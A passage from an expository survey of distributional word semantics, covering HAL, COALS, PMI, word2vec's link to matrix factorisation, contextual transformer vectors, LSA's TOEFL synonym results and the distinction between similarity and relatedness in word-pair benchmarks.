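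LSA also relies more on dimensionality reduction than HAL does. LSA needed SVD to give *human* and *user* similar vectors, because the two words never appeared in the same title. HAL's columns are words, so two words that never occur together can have similar vectors before any reduction if they occur near the same words.

### Similar words that rarely meet

Suppose one text contains "she crossed the road slowly" and another contains "she crossed the street slowly". With a five-word window, *road* gets a 5 for *the*, a 4 for *crossed* and a 3 for *she* in its row, and a 5 for *slowly* in its column. *Street* gets the same numbers, so the cosine of the two vectors is 1, although the words never occur together. In Lund and Burgess's corpus, *road* and *street* also had very similar vectors but tended not to co-occur. *Coffee* and *tea* had similar vectors too, and often occurred together.

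Burgess distinguishes local co-occurrence, in which two words appear near each other, from global co-occurrence, in which they appear near the same other words. *Cradle* and *baby* often appear together, but they fit into different sentences and so have different neighbours. *Bed* and *table* fit into many of the same sentences, so they share neighbours even when they don't appear together. Lund and Burgess concluded that HAL's vectors measure how well one word can replace another, which makes HAL a rather literal application of Harris's comparison of *oculist* and *eye-doctor*.

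Burgess and his colleagues also tested how direct co-occurrence relates to association. They took 389 pairs in which the second word was among people's most common responses to the first, and compared the rank of each response with how often the pair co-occurred in HAL's window. The correlation was .25 overall, .48 for pairs that were close neighbours in HAL's space, and .05 for the others. Burgess inferred that co-occurrence is related to association mainly when the words are similar. All the pairs were very strong associates, so the result doesn't settle how co-occurrence and association are related in general.

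Shared contexts matter in later models too. *Distributional hypothesis as isomorphism between word-word co-occurrence and analogical parallelograms* describes an experiment by Chiang and colleagues, who removed or replaced sentences containing both words of pairs such as *France* and *Paris*, then trained models on the altered corpus. The models did only slightly worse on analogies that used those pairs. But direct co-occurrence can have a large effect. *Effects of High-Order Co-occurrences on Word Semantic Similarities* tracked a model's word vectors as it processed a corpus one paragraph at a time. The similarity of two words rose sharply when they appeared in the same paragraph, fell when one appeared without the other, and rose only slightly through indirect links. How much shared contexts and direct co-occurrence each contribute therefore depends on the model and the test.

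### Why common words distort the distances

The original HAL used its weighted counts without correcting for how common the neighbouring words were. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Existing Word Embedding Approaches* (2023) explains that the columns for very frequent words then have far too much influence on the distances. The effect is easy to see if the invented counts for *dog*, *puppy* and *truck* get a third column:

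| | near *vet* | near *road* | near *the* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *dog* | 24 | 7 | 250 |
| *puppy* | 4 | 3 | 20 |
| *truck* | 0 | 10 | 100 |

Without the column for *the*, *dog* had a cosine of 0.94 with *puppy* and 0.28 with *truck*. With it, the cosines are 0.988 and 0.993, so *dog* is now closer to *truck* than to *puppy*. *The* makes up about 90% of the counts for *dog* and *truck* but only 74% of those for *puppy*, and this difference outweighs the differences in the other columns. Scaling the vectors to the same length doesn't help, since it changes all of a word's entries by the same factor. Keeping only the most variable columns may make the problem worse, because the largest counts also tend to vary most. LSA largely avoids the problem by dividing each count by the word's entropy.

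Shaoul reports a separate problem with word frequency. Even after HAL's scaling, common words tend to lie closer to other words than rare ones do. People also recognise common words faster, so a measure of how crowded a word's neighbourhood is might seem to predict reaction times only because it reflects frequency. Shaoul and Chris Westbury therefore divided each vector by the word's frequency instead of using HAL's scaling, and neighbourhood crowding no longer correlated with frequency.

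Rohde, Gonnerman and Plaut corrected the columns in a successor to HAL called COALS, the Correlated Occurrence Analogue to Lexical Semantics. It replaces each count with a measure of whether two words co-occur more often than their separate frequencies would predict. The table above contains 418 co-occurrences, of which *dog* has 281 and *the* has 370. If the two words were unrelated, they would co-occur about 281 × 370 / 418 = 249 times. The actual count is 250, so this large number is almost uninformative. *Dog* occurs with *vet* more often than expected (24 times rather than 19) and with *road* less often (7 times rather than 13).

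COALS expresses the difference as a correlation. If N is the total number of co-occurrences, R the total for the row and C the total for the column, the new entry is

(N × count − R × C) / √(R × (N − R) × C × (N − C)).

This gives 0.11 for *dog* and *vet*, 0.02 for *dog* and *the*, and −0.15 for *dog* and *road*. The method then sets negative values to 0 and takes the square root of positive ones, steps that *Combining entity co-occurrence with specialized word embeddings to measure entity relation* also lists. The square root narrows the gap between strong and weak links. The table becomes:

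| | near *vet* | near *road* | near *the* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *dog* | 0.32 | 0 | 0.14 |
| *puppy* | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0 |
| *truck* | 0 | 0.35 | 0.21 |

*Dog* now has a cosine of 0.66 with *puppy* and 0.21 with *truck*, so the more closely related word again scores higher. Rohde and his colleagues also left out function words such as *the*. According to Harispe and colleagues, COALS uses a weighted window of four words. It merges the counts for words before and after, so it loses the record of word order that distinguished HAL from LSA. Rohde and his colleagues used SVD to shorten the vectors. These changes make COALS considerably more like LSA than the original HAL was.

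### From counting to predicting

Another common correction is pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of the actual count divided by the expected count. It is 0.24 for *dog* and *vet* and 0.005 for *dog* and *the*. For *truck* and *vet*, which never co-occur, it is the logarithm of 0, or minus infinity. Researchers usually avoid this by replacing all negative values with 0. *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) offers some intuitive support for this practice, since people readily connect Canada with snow but would hardly think of it as lacking deserts.

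By then many researchers had turned to models that learn by prediction. The best known is word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013. In the version that Levy and Goldberg studied, every word has one vector for its role as a target and another for its role as a neighbour. The program goes through the corpus and takes each word together with a word near it. It multiplies the target's vector and the neighbour's vector entry by entry and adds up the products to get a number x. The formula

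σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

turns x into an estimate of the probability that the pair really came from the corpus. The program then adjusts both vectors slightly to raise this estimate. For each real pair it also makes up k false ones by combining the target with words drawn at random from the corpus, and adjusts the vectors to lower the estimates for those. *Road* and *street* need high values of x with many of the same neighbours, so their vectors tend to become similar.

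This looks very different from filling in a table, but Levy and Goldberg proved that the two are closely related. Let A be the number of times a given pair occurs in the corpus, and B the average number of times the program makes up the same pair. Training tries to maximise the sum of

A log σ(x) + B log σ(−x)

over all pairs. If each x can take any value independently of the others, the best value for a pair is the one at which σ(x) equals A / (A + B), the fraction of its appearances that are real. Solving for x gives x = log(A / B). Random drawing produces each pair k times as often as one would expect from the words' frequencies, so B is k times the expected count. Therefore

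x = log(actual count / expected count) − log k = PMI − log k.

The ideal word2vec vectors, multiplied together, would reproduce a table of PMI values, each lowered by the same constant. Factorising a table means splitting it into two smaller tables whose product reproduces it, and SVD is one way to do this. Word2vec factorises the table implicitly, because it never builds the table.

The proof requires enough dimensions for every x to take its best value. Real models have too few, so they can only approximate these values. Word2vec gives more weight to accuracy on frequent pairs, while SVD weights all cells equally. Levy and Goldberg trained word2vec on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia, with one false pair for each real one. Its score on the training objective was 31% away from the ideal with 100 dimensions and 7% away with 1,000. SVD vectors did at least as well as word2vec's on the rating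 benchmarks, but worse on analogies.

Word2vec's success is therefore no evidence that prediction extracts a kind of meaning that counting misses, since both draw on how often words occur near each other. The result does help the psychological case, because a learner could approach the same vectors by making small adjustments after each sentence, without storing billions of counts. Burgess had already reported in 1998 that HAL and a type of neural network that learns from context gave very similar results on the same input. Vectors of this kind are still in use. Stanford NLP, the group behind the word2vec rival GloVe, lists a 2025 paper titled *A New Pair of GloVes* on its website.

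### A new vector in every sentence

LSA, HAL, COALS and word2vec all give each word a single vector, so the vector for *bank* has to represent both a place that holds money and the side of a river. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses this example to introduce contextual models, which compute a new vector for a word each time it occurs. The vector for *bank* in a sentence about withdrawing money therefore differs from the one in a sentence about a swimmer.

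Most contextual models are transformers, the type of neural network behind systems such as ChatGPT. A transformer starts with a fixed vector for each word or word fragment, then passes it through layers that add information from the surrounding text. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) examines what semantic information the fixed vectors already contain. The layers can change these vectors a great deal. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) cites a 2019 finding that a fixed vector for each word can explain less than 5% of the variation in the contextual vectors of BERT, an early transformer.

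This makes it difficult to compare a large language model with human ratings, because people usually rate words without a sentence around them. A common solution is to collect many sentences that contain the word and average the word's vectors across them. *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (2025) uses 100 sentences per word and takes the vectors from the last layer. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) uses 50 sentences from a large collection of web text and computes a separate average for each layer. If the model splits a word into fragments, both methods average the fragments' vectors too. As in HAL, the result is a single vector that summarizes many contexts, but each vector in the average comes from a network that has processed the whole sentence.

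Averaging is slow because the model must process dozens of sentences for every word. *Where meaning lives* (2026) compares it with two quicker methods across ten models. One gives the model the word alone, and the other puts the word in the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?" *One Word Is Not Enough* finds that the right prompt can greatly improve vectors from models designed to represent whole texts. Other researchers skip the model's layers and reuse its fixed input vectors, as the WordLlama system does. *StaRSE* (2026), which builds compact vectors for Russian, explains that fixed vectors remain attractive where computing power or memory is limited.

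A large language model therefore has no single vector for *dog* that researchers can look up. They have to choose a layer, a set of sentences or a prompt, much as Lund and Burgess had to choose a window. *From Associations to Activations* also notes that contextual vectors tend to lie in a narrow cone, pointing in roughly the same direction whatever the word. Two unrelated words can then have a misleadingly high cosine because of what nearly all the vectors share, just as *dog* and *truck* did when the column for *the* dominated their counts.

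## Learning a vocabulary from text: LSA and the synonym test

Landauer and Dumais based their case for LSA as a psychological theory on a puzzle about children's vocabulary. Researchers estimate how many words people know by testing them on a random sample from a large dictionary and scaling up the results. By these estimates, American high school graduates know between 40,000 and 100,000 words, and older schoolchildren learn about 10 to 15 new ones a day. Most of these must come from reading, because lessons add only perhaps 100 words a year and by the middle of primary school children know nearly all the words they hear. Print also contains about four times as many different words as speech.

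Yet children don't seem to read enough to learn so many words. The average fifth-grader reads for about 21 minutes a day, which at 165 words a minute comes to about 50 paragraphs of 70 words. In studies that tested children before and after they read passages from school books, they got about one more word right for every 20 paragraphs they read. At that rate, a fifth-grader should learn about 2.5 words a day from reading.

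Landauer and Dumais call this a case of Plato's problem, which is that people know much more than their experience seems to contain. Plato thought that people have most of their knowledge from the start and need only hints to complete it. Noam Chomsky and his followers similarly argue that children must have innate knowledge of language. Landauer and Dumais suggest instead that reading a paragraph also improves a child's knowledge of words that are not in it. LSA works this way because changing one cell of its table can alter every word's vector.

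### Eighty questions

To show that LSA could learn word meanings at all, Landauer and Dumais first tested it on 80 old questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL), which many universities require of foreign applicants. Each question gives a word and four options, and the test-taker picks the option closest in meaning. For *levied*, the options are *imposed*, *believed*, *requested* and *correlated*. Turney's *Mining the Web for Synonyms* (2001) gives their LSA cosines with *levied* as .70, .09, .05 and −.03, so the model's answer is *imposed*.

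With 300 dimensions, the encyclopaedia model got 50 questions right. Six others involved words that the encyclopaedia lacked, and Landauer and Dumais gave the model a quarter of a point for each, as if it had guessed. Its total was 51.5 out of 80, or 64.4%. A large sample of applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged 51.6, or 64.5%. The model's mistakes also resembled theirs to some extent. Among the wrong options, the cosines correlated with how often students chose each one, at .44 on average.

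The near-tie is less precise than it looks because the test has only 80 questions. Freitag, Blume and colleagues (2005), in *New experiments in distributional representations of synonymy*, questioned the statistical significance of results on this test and built a replacement with thousands of questions. *TOEFL Synonym Questions (State of the art)*, a list of results maintained by the Association for Computational Linguistics, gives LSA's score a 95% confidence interval of 53% to 75%.

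The number of dimensions made a large difference. Landauer and Dumais report this after correcting for guessing with the formula

(share correct − 0.25) / 0.75,

which turns 64.4% into 52.5% and pure guessing into 0. With two or three dimensions, the corrected score was 13%. It was between 45% and 53% over a fairly broad range around 300 dimensions. With no reduction, so that each word kept all 30,473 of its numbers, it was 16%. Reducing the table to about 300 dimensions thus roughly tripled the score.

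### Learning about words from passages that lack them

The next experiment measured how much LSA learns about a word from passages that don't contain it. Suppose that *levied* occurs in 20 of the encyclopaedia samples. Landauer and Dumais would pick, say, four of these at random and replace *levied* in them with a nonsense word. They would then run SVD and put the nonsense word into the test question in place of *levied*. They varied the average number of samples containing a nonsense word from 2 to 22, and the size of the whole corpus from 2,500 to 30,473 samples.

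Instead of counting right answers, Landauer and Dumais measured how clearly the right option stood out. They took its cosine with the nonsense word, subtracted the average cosine of the three wrong options, and divided by the standard deviation of those three, a measure of how much they vary. The result, z, rose with the number of samples that contained the nonsense word. It also rose with the number of samples that contained none of the tested words, and each kind of sample helped more when there were more of the other. If T is the total number of samples and S the number that contain the word, this formula fits the results closely (with logarithms to base 10):

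z = 0.128 × log(0.076 × T) × log(31.91 × S)

To apply the formula to a child, they imagined a seventh-grader who had read 3.8 million words, the equivalent of 25,000 samples. For a word that she has met twice, z is 0.76, which they convert into about a 46% chance of a right answer. Meeting the word a third time raises the chance to 49%. Reading a paragraph without the word raises it by only a few millionths, but every paragraph leaves out tens of thousands of words. Most of the words it does contain are common ones that she already knows, so the average gain per word read is small. Using word frequencies from a five-million-word corpus of school reading, Landauer and Dumais added up the gains over the whole vocabulary:

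- words in the paragraph: 70 × 0.0007 = 0.05 words learned
- all other words: 0.15 words learned
- total: 0.20 words per paragraph, or 10 words a day from 50 paragraphs

Three quarters of the learning is therefore indirect. The direct part, 0.05 words per paragraph, equals the one word in 20 paragraphs that the reading studies found. If children learn as LSA does, those studies missed most of the learning because they tested only words that the children had just read.

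This neat solution rests on a long chain of estimates. Landauer and Dumais had no large corpus of children's reading to analyse, so they assumed that a formula fitted to an encyclopaedia would also hold for school books. They treated a 70-word paragraph as equal to a sample about twice as long, although when they checked this by halving the samples, the results hardly changed. They also had no measurements of children improving on words absent from their reading.

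Such improvements would be hard to detect. Ronald Carver and Robert Leibert tested children before and after a summer reading programme, and concluded that children don't learn word meanings from ordinary reading. Landauer and Dumais reply that LSA would predict a gain of about 600 words in that study, which is at most 0.2% of the total vocabulary and far too little to show up on a 100-question test taken by 50 students. The reply is fair, but it also means a study of this kind could not have confirmed LSA's prediction.

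### A conservative and a radical reading

Landauer and Dumais offer two interpretations of their results. The conservative one is that a substantial part of the information needed to answer vocabulary questions can be inferred from how words are used in text. They do not consider this trivial, because many theories hold that learners must start with special knowledge about language, which LSA did not have.

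The radical interpretation treats LSA's mechanism as "a possible theory about all human knowledge acquisition". On this interpretation, people learn so much from so little because their minds, like LSA, fit a mass of weak connections into the right number of dimensions. The conservative interpretation requires only that some procedure can get the answers out of text, while the radical one also requires that the procedure works because it reduces the dimensions, and that people do something similar.

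### Does it take SVD?

The main evidence that SVD mattered was that LSA did badly without it. But Turney scored 73.75% using pointwise mutual information (PMI) with no reduction. Landauer and Dumais had suggested that a mutual information analysis would do about as badly as their unreduced table. Turney sent queries to AltaVista, a search engine covering 350 million web pages. Of the pages with *imposed*, about 0.2% also had *levied* within ten words of it, compared with 0.004% of the pages with *believed*. To avoid picking antonyms, he left out pages where either word occurred near *not*. With enough text, synonyms evidently occur together often enough to answer most of the questions, although Landauer and Dumais had thought this might be rare because a writer needs only one of them.

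Turney warns that he used far more text and much smaller contexts than LSA. When he counted words as occurring together if they appeared anywhere on the same page, his score fell to 62.5%.

*Extracting Semantic Representations from Word Co-occurrence Statistics* (2007), by Bullinaria and Levy, makes a fairer comparison because it uses the same encyclopaedia text as LSA. (This is Joseph Levy, not the Levy of Levy and Goldberg.) They built a table with words for both rows and columns, like HAL's, and counted only neighbours within a few words. They replaced the counts with PMI values, set the negative ones to 0, and compared words by cosine. This method scored 72.5% without SVD, and 85% when it used the British National Corpus, a varied collection of about 90 million words.

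| Method | Corpus | Reduction | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSA (1997) | encyclopaedia, 4.6 million words | 300 dimensions | 64.4% |
| LSA's table without SVD | same encyclopaedia | none | 36.8% |
| PMI from web searches (2001) | 350 million web pages | none | 73.75% |
| PMI and cosine (2007) | same encyclopaedia | none | 72.5% |
| PMI and cosine (2007) | British National Corpus, samples of 4.6 million words | none | 60.4% |
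| PMI and cosine (2007) | British National Corpus, 90 million words | none | 85% |
| PMI, cosine and SVD (2012) | web text, 2 billion words | 5,000 dimensions | 100% |

LSA's unreduced table therefore did badly because its columns were articles. When the columns are words, synonyms can have similar rows before any reduction, as *road* and *street* did in HAL. This weakens the radical reading, because the step that was supposed to explain the learning is optional, and strengthens the conservative one, because a simpler procedure extracted the same information from the same text.

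SVD may still matter for a learner with limited experience. Bullinaria and Levy's method averaged only 60.4% with encyclopaedia-sized samples of the British National Corpus, and they suggest that corpora this small may need something like LSA's dimensionality reduction. They think a child would be "lucky to experience 10 million words", whereas Landauer and Dumais assume about 50 million words of speech alone by seventh grade.

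SVD can also improve a table that already works well. Bullinaria and Levy got a perfect score on the synonym test in 2012, according to ACL's list. They reduced a PMI table to 5,000 dimensions and raised the singular values to the power 0.25, which stops the strongest dimensions from dominating.

### Choosing the dimensions on the test

Landauer and Dumais chose 300 dimensions because that number scored best on the same 80 questions used to test the model. A child learning words has no answer key with which to make such a choice. 300 may also have done best by luck, since the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high.

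They admit that the search for the best number of dimensions "takes some advantage of chance", but answer that no number should do much better than the others unless the mechanism is real. They also tested whether scores rise and then fall as dimensions are added. They fitted one curve to the scores below 300 dimensions and another to the scores above, leaving out the score at 300 so as not to favour the peak they had picked. The first curve rose and the second fell, and each slope had less than a 1 in 5,000 probability of arising by chance. They also left out the very low score for the unreduced table, so that it could not create the fall by itself.

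This is a good reason to think the hump is not an accident, but LSA's match with the students is less secure. Corrected scores of 45% to 53% around the peak correspond to 59% to 64% of questions right, so LSA could easily have scored a few points below the students if the number of dimensions had been chosen in advance. Landauer and Dumais suggest that evolution or experience might find the right number without an answer key, adjusting it by trial and error according to how well it predicts which words occur together.

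The same caution applies to later scores. In 2007, Bullinaria and Levy tried many combinations of weighting, window and distance measure, and reported the best. In 2012 they got a perfect score using settings they had chosen to do well on four tests, including this one.

### The same score by different routes

Landauer and Dumais concede that even a model that solved the same problem as people, from the same data, "would not prove that the model solves the problem in the same way". They ask for a simulation showing that the proposed mechanism gives humanlike results on natural data, which LSA provides, and for evidence that people use the mechanism. They warn that experiments might fail to find such evidence even if the theory is true, because each of the connections involved is so weak.

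The scores on ACL's list reveal little about the methods behind them. A program that looked words up in *Roget's Thesaurus* scored 78.75%. Another scored 96.25% using WordNet, a database in which lexicographers have grouped words into sets of synonyms. Both programs relied on people having already recorded which words are alike.

In *Semantic vector evaluation and human performance on a new vocabulary MCQ test*, Levy, Bullinaria and McCormick (2017) compared people and models more closely. They wrote 200 new questions about nouns, half about common words and half about rarer ones. Students who spoke only English averaged 79%, and other students averaged 71%. Five sets of vectors, including some from word2vec and GloVe, scored between 86.5% and 92%.

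Word frequency also affected the models and the students differently. The English-only students got 86% of the common words right but 72% of the rare ones. The vectors from Bullinaria and Levy's 2012 method got 89% of the common words right and 93% of the rare ones. Even the rarest word in the questions occurred 98 times in their corpus of two billion words, and the other corpora were larger. Levy and colleagues point out that nobody could read that much in a lifetime. They consider LSA, which learned from a few million words, arguably the better model of how people learn, despite its lower score.

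### What a right answer requires

To answer the question about *levied*, LSA only has to place the word closer to *imposed* than to *believed*, *requested* or *correlated*. It doesn't need to distinguish levying from imposing, or to represent the fact that governments levy taxes. How precisely a word's meaning must be represented also depends on the wrong options. In one of the 2017 questions, the word was *benefit* and the options were *welfare*, *flask*, *advantage* and *lipstick*. The intended answer was *welfare*, but two of the three best students and four of the five sets of vectors got it wrong, presumably by choosing *advantage*. If *advantage* had been replaced with another household object, a very vague idea of *benefit* would have been enough.

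Landauer and Dumais say they are concerned only with how similar words are in meaning, not with how people use them in sentences or what the words refer to. They also grant that the test was limited, so that much of each word's meaning "may have gone undetected on both sides". The same limit applies to the puzzle they set out to solve, how children learn 10 to 15 words a day. Researchers mostly use multiple-choice tests to measure children's vocabulary too, so that figure counts the words a child knows well enough to pass such a test.

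Landauer and Dumais also examined how LSA represents digits, which did not require it to choose between options. People are slower to say which of two digits is larger when the digits are close in value, and their reaction times suggest that they represent digits by the logarithms of their values, with 8 and 9 closer together than 1 and 2. When Landauer and Dumais mapped LSA's vectors for the digits 1 to 9, the main dimension put them in numerical order, with almost logarithmic spacing. Larger digits are also rarer in English, following a similar logarithmic pattern, so the dimension may partly reflect frequency. The map also does not explain how people add and subtract exactly, which Landauer and Dumais leave as an open question.

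## Similarity, relatedness and association: what word-pair ratings measure

A synonym test shows only which of four words a model places closest to another. To test whether a model also ranks moderately similar and dissimilar pairs correctly, researchers use word-pair benchmarks, which are lists of word pairs with average human ratings. A model's score is the rank correlation between the ratings and its cosines. But two words can be close in more than one sense, and a model's score depends heavily on which sense the raters had in mind.

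### Cup and mug, coffee and cup

Two words are semantically similar to the extent that they stand for the same kind of thing. *Cup* and *mug* are very similar, because both are small vessels for drinking. Semantic relatedness is any connection in meaning, so it includes similarity, but many related words are not similar. *Coffee* and *cup*, for example, are closely related because people drink coffee from cups. But in *SimLex-999*, Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) point out that coffee is a plant or a hot drink, while a cup is a solid object that somebody made.

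One way to tell similarity from relatedness is to imagine somebody mixing up the two words. In *Word meaning in minds and machines*, Lake and Murphy say that one of them tends to confuse SUVs with mini-vans, and people usually understand him anyway. If he confused *SUV* with *wheel*, they write, people would have to conclude that he was very confused about at least one of the words. *SUV* and *wheel* are related because every SUV has wheels, but an SUV is not similar to a wheel. *Cat* and *meow* are also related without being similar, since a cat is an animal and a meow is a sound.

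Association is the tendency of one word to bring another to mind. Researchers measure it by showing people a cue word and asking for the first word they think of. The strength of an association is the share of people who give that response to the cue. In a University of South Florida database of about 5,000 cues, 42% of people responded to *refrigerator* with *food*. *Comparative Probing of Lexical Semantics Theories for Cognitive Plausibility and Technological Usefulness* (Branco, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) describes a larger collection, SWOW, which has responses from 83,863 people to 12,217 cues.

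Associated words are usually related in meaning, but *wiggle* and *giggle* are associated mainly because they sound alike. Words can also be very similar without being strongly associated. Few people think of *dromedary* first when given *camel*, because the word is rare. Hill and colleagues compared the Florida association strengths with a measure of similarity based on WordNet, which arranges its sets of synonyms in a hierarchy of kinds. The two measures correlated at .65, so strong associates tend to be similar. But over 10% of the associated pairs, including *refrigerator* and *food*, scored below .25 for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1.

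Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Hill and colleagues often use "association" to mean relatedness in general, and many papers call any word-pair rating a similarity rating.

### The neighbours of *dog*

A word's nearest neighbours in a model quickly indicate which relation the model's cosines reflect. Lake and Murphy compared a published list of LSA's neighbours for *dog* with lists from two later models, CBOW and BERT. CBOW is a version of word2vec that learns to predict a word from the average of the surrounding words' vectors. For BERT, they used the fixed input vectors.

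| Model | Nine nearest neighbours of *dog* |
|---|---|
| LSA | *barked, dogs, wagging, collie, leash, barking, lassie, kennel, wag* |
| CBOW | *dogs, puppy, pup, canine, pet, doggie, beagle, dachshund, cat* |
| BERT | *dogs, cat, horse, animal, canine, pig, puppy, bulldog, hound* |

Everything on LSA's list relates to dogs, but only *dogs*, *collie* and *lassie* name dogs. Barking is an action, and a kennel is a structure. Lake and Murphy would have expected names of similar animals, such as *cat*, *wolf* and *coyote*. LSA also places *horse* closer to *saddle* (.91) than to *horses* (.83). These results are understandable because LSA tends to give high similarity scores to words that belong to the same topic.

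The later models' lists of neighbours for *dog* contain only animals, though BERT puts *pig* as close to *dog* as *bulldog*. This improvement may not be due to learning by prediction, because CBOW also learned from 630 billion words, over 100,000 times as many as the original LSA. Lake and Murphy note that another CBOW model, trained on film subtitles, had a mixed list of neighbours for *elephant*, much like LSA's for *dog*.

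LSA's synonym test could easily have missed this weakness. Hill and colleagues say that such tests separate similarity from relatedness, but a test can do so only if some of its wrong options are related to the target word. If *taxes* had been among the options for *levied*, LSA might well have chosen it.

### Four sets of ratings

Four benchmarks account for most of the published scores:

| Benchmark | Pairs | What people rated | Agreement between raters |
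|---|---|---|---|
| Rubenstein and Goodenough (1965) | 65 | similarity | .85 |
| WordSim-353 (2001) | 353 | mostly relatedness | .61 |
| MEN (2012) | 3,000 | relatedness | .68 |
| SimLex-999 (2014) | 999 | similarity | .67 |

Herbert Rubenstein and John Goodenough used ratings of noun pairs to test the distributional hypothesis. Hill and colleagues report that 15 people rated the pairs for "similarity of meaning". *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2016) reports that Rubenstein and Goodenough found that pairs with higher ratings also tended to occur in more similar contexts. Hill and colleagues point out that the pairs with low ratings are unrelated as well as dissimilar. A model of pure relatedness would therefore rank them low too.

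The instructions for WordSim-353 mixed up similarity and relatedness. They asked for a "similarity score" from 0 to 10, but defined 0 as "totally unrelated" and 10 as "VERY closely related". They also told raters to count opposites as similar. *Money* and *cash* score 9.15, and *stock* and *jaguar* score 0.92. *Coffee* and *cup* score higher than *car* and *train*, although cars and trains are both vehicles with wheels and windows.

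For MEN, Elia Bruni and colleagues asked raters to judge relatedness without using a numerical scale. A rater compared each pair with 50 others, and the pair's score is the number of times the rater judged it the more related of the two. The words came from a collection of labelled images, so most of them are concrete. This method doesn't allow the usual calculation of agreement between raters, but two of MEN's creators also rated all 3,000 pairs on a scale from 1 to 7. *Rethinking Word Similarity* (2025) reports that their ratings correlated at .68 with each other, and that their average correlated at .84 with the MEN scores.

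Hill and colleagues designed SimLex-999 to measure similarity alone. They took 900 pairs from the Florida association database, so that many would be related without being similar, and made 99 unassociated pairs by combining words at random. Two thirds of the pairs are noun pairs, and the rest are verb pairs and adjective pairs. In the instructions, they gave *cup* and *mug* as an example of synonyms and *alligator* and *crocodile* as an example of near-synonyms. They also warned that *car* and *tyre* are related but "represent entirely different types of thing".

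Hill and colleagues recruited 500 raters online, all native English speakers in the United States. Each rated 119 pairs on a slider from 0 to 6, and about 50 people rated each pair. As a check, raters occasionally had to pick the most similar of three related pairs, such as *bread* and *butter*, *bread* and *toast*, and *stale* and *bread*. Hill and colleagues discarded the ratings of 99 people who failed one of these checks or disagreed too much with the other raters. They published the averages on a scale from 0 to 10. *Student* and *pupil* score 9.40, while the opposites *smart* and *dumb* score 0.60.

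To find out how much the instructions mattered, Hill and colleagues had another 100 people rate the WordSim-353 pairs using the SimLex-999 instructions. The average rating fell from 5.91 to 4.07. An earlier study had sorted the WordSim-353 pairs into similar pairs and pairs that were only related, with the unrelated pairs in both groups. The new ratings correlated with the old ones at .73 in the first group, but only .38 in the second. People evidently can judge similarity separately from relatedness if the instructions explain the difference.

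### How the same model can score 1.0 and 0.2

Suppose that a model and two groups of people rank four word pairs from closest to least close. One group ranks them by relatedness and the other by similarity. (The rankings are invented.)

| Pair | Model | People, by relatedness | People, by similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *coffee*–*cup* | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| *coffee*–*tea* | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| *cup*–*mug* | 3 | 3 | 1 |
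| *car*–*banana* | 4 | 4 | 4 |

When there are no ties, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and n is the number of pairs. The model matches the relatedness ranking exactly, so every d is 0 and it scores 1.0. Compared with the similarity ranking, *coffee*–*cup* and *cup*–*mug* are each two places out. The squared differences add up to 8, and the score is 1 − 48/60 = 0.2.

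The model scores as high as 0.2 only because both groups put *car*–*banana* last. Without that pair, its ranking would be the exact reverse of the similarity ranking, and it would score −1. Unrelated pairs are easy to place, so a model that cannot tell similarity from relatedness can still score well on a benchmark with many of them. When Hill and colleagues tested models on only the 333 most strongly associated pairs in SimLex-999, every model scored lower than it did on the full set.

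The two human rankings conflict, so a single list of cosines also cannot match both. Lake and Murphy make a related objection to papers that use the same cosines to predict both similarity and association. They argue that the two are psychologically different, so researchers need to make clear which one a cosine is supposed to represent.

### Scores from 2014 to 2026

Baroni, Dinu and Kruszewski (2014), in *Don't count, predict!*, compared 36 models that count co-occurrences with 48 versions of CBOW, a prediction model, all built from the same corpus of 2.8 billion words. Some of the counting models used SVD, as LSA does, but they counted neighbouring words, whereas LSA counts words in passages. With the best settings for each benchmark, the counting models scored .62 on WordSim-353 and .72 on a test portion of MEN, while CBOW scored .75 and .80. Baroni and colleagues had experience building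 counting models, and admitted to a "secret wish" that the excitement about prediction would turn out to be hype.

The predictive models were also much less sensitive to their settings. The worst of them scored .60 on WordSim-353, compared with .16 for the worst counting model. But an older set of predictive vectors, which had taken two months to train, scored only .48. Baroni and colleagues point out that they would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had tested only those vectors.

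Hill and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on a corpus of about 150 million words. Their version of LSA did best on MEN, and word2vec did best on WordSim-353 and SimLex-999. All the models they tested did worse on SimLex-999 than on the other two benchmarks, and word2vec reached only .41 on it even with a larger corpus. They attribute the low scores to words such as *coffee* and *cup*, which occur together so often that models overestimate how similar they are.

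*How Can BERT Help Lexical Semantics Tasks?* (2019) found that BERT's contextual vectors did better than older, non-contextual ones on SimLex-999 but worse on WordSim-353 and MEN. *Rethinking Word Similarity* trained a classifier to identify words from a language model's vectors, then measured similarity by how readily the classifier confused one word with another. This method scored .66 on MEN, .67 on WordSim-353 and .44 on SimLex-999, slightly better than cosines from the same model.

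Models built to represent whole texts, which search systems use, do much better. In December 2025, *One Word Is Not Enough* reported scores for seven of them, first with each word alone and then with the best of several short prompts, such as "meaning: dog". Here are four of the seven:

| Model | SimLex-999 | WordSim-353 | MEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| embed-english-v3.0 (Cohere) | .60 → .69 | .72 → .76 | .75 → .76 |
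| text-embedding-3-large (OpenAI) | .57 → .65 | .72 → .81 | .78 → .86 |
| voyage-3 (Voyage AI) | −.07 → .59 | −.08 → .72 | .10 → .83 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B (Alibaba) | .29 → .57 | .36 → .54 | .44 → .71 |

When voyage-3 was given single words, its cosines were almost uncorrelated with the ratings. Adding a few words to the input raised the correlation, so the model already had the information. A low score can therefore reflect how researchers obtained the vectors as well as what the model has learned.

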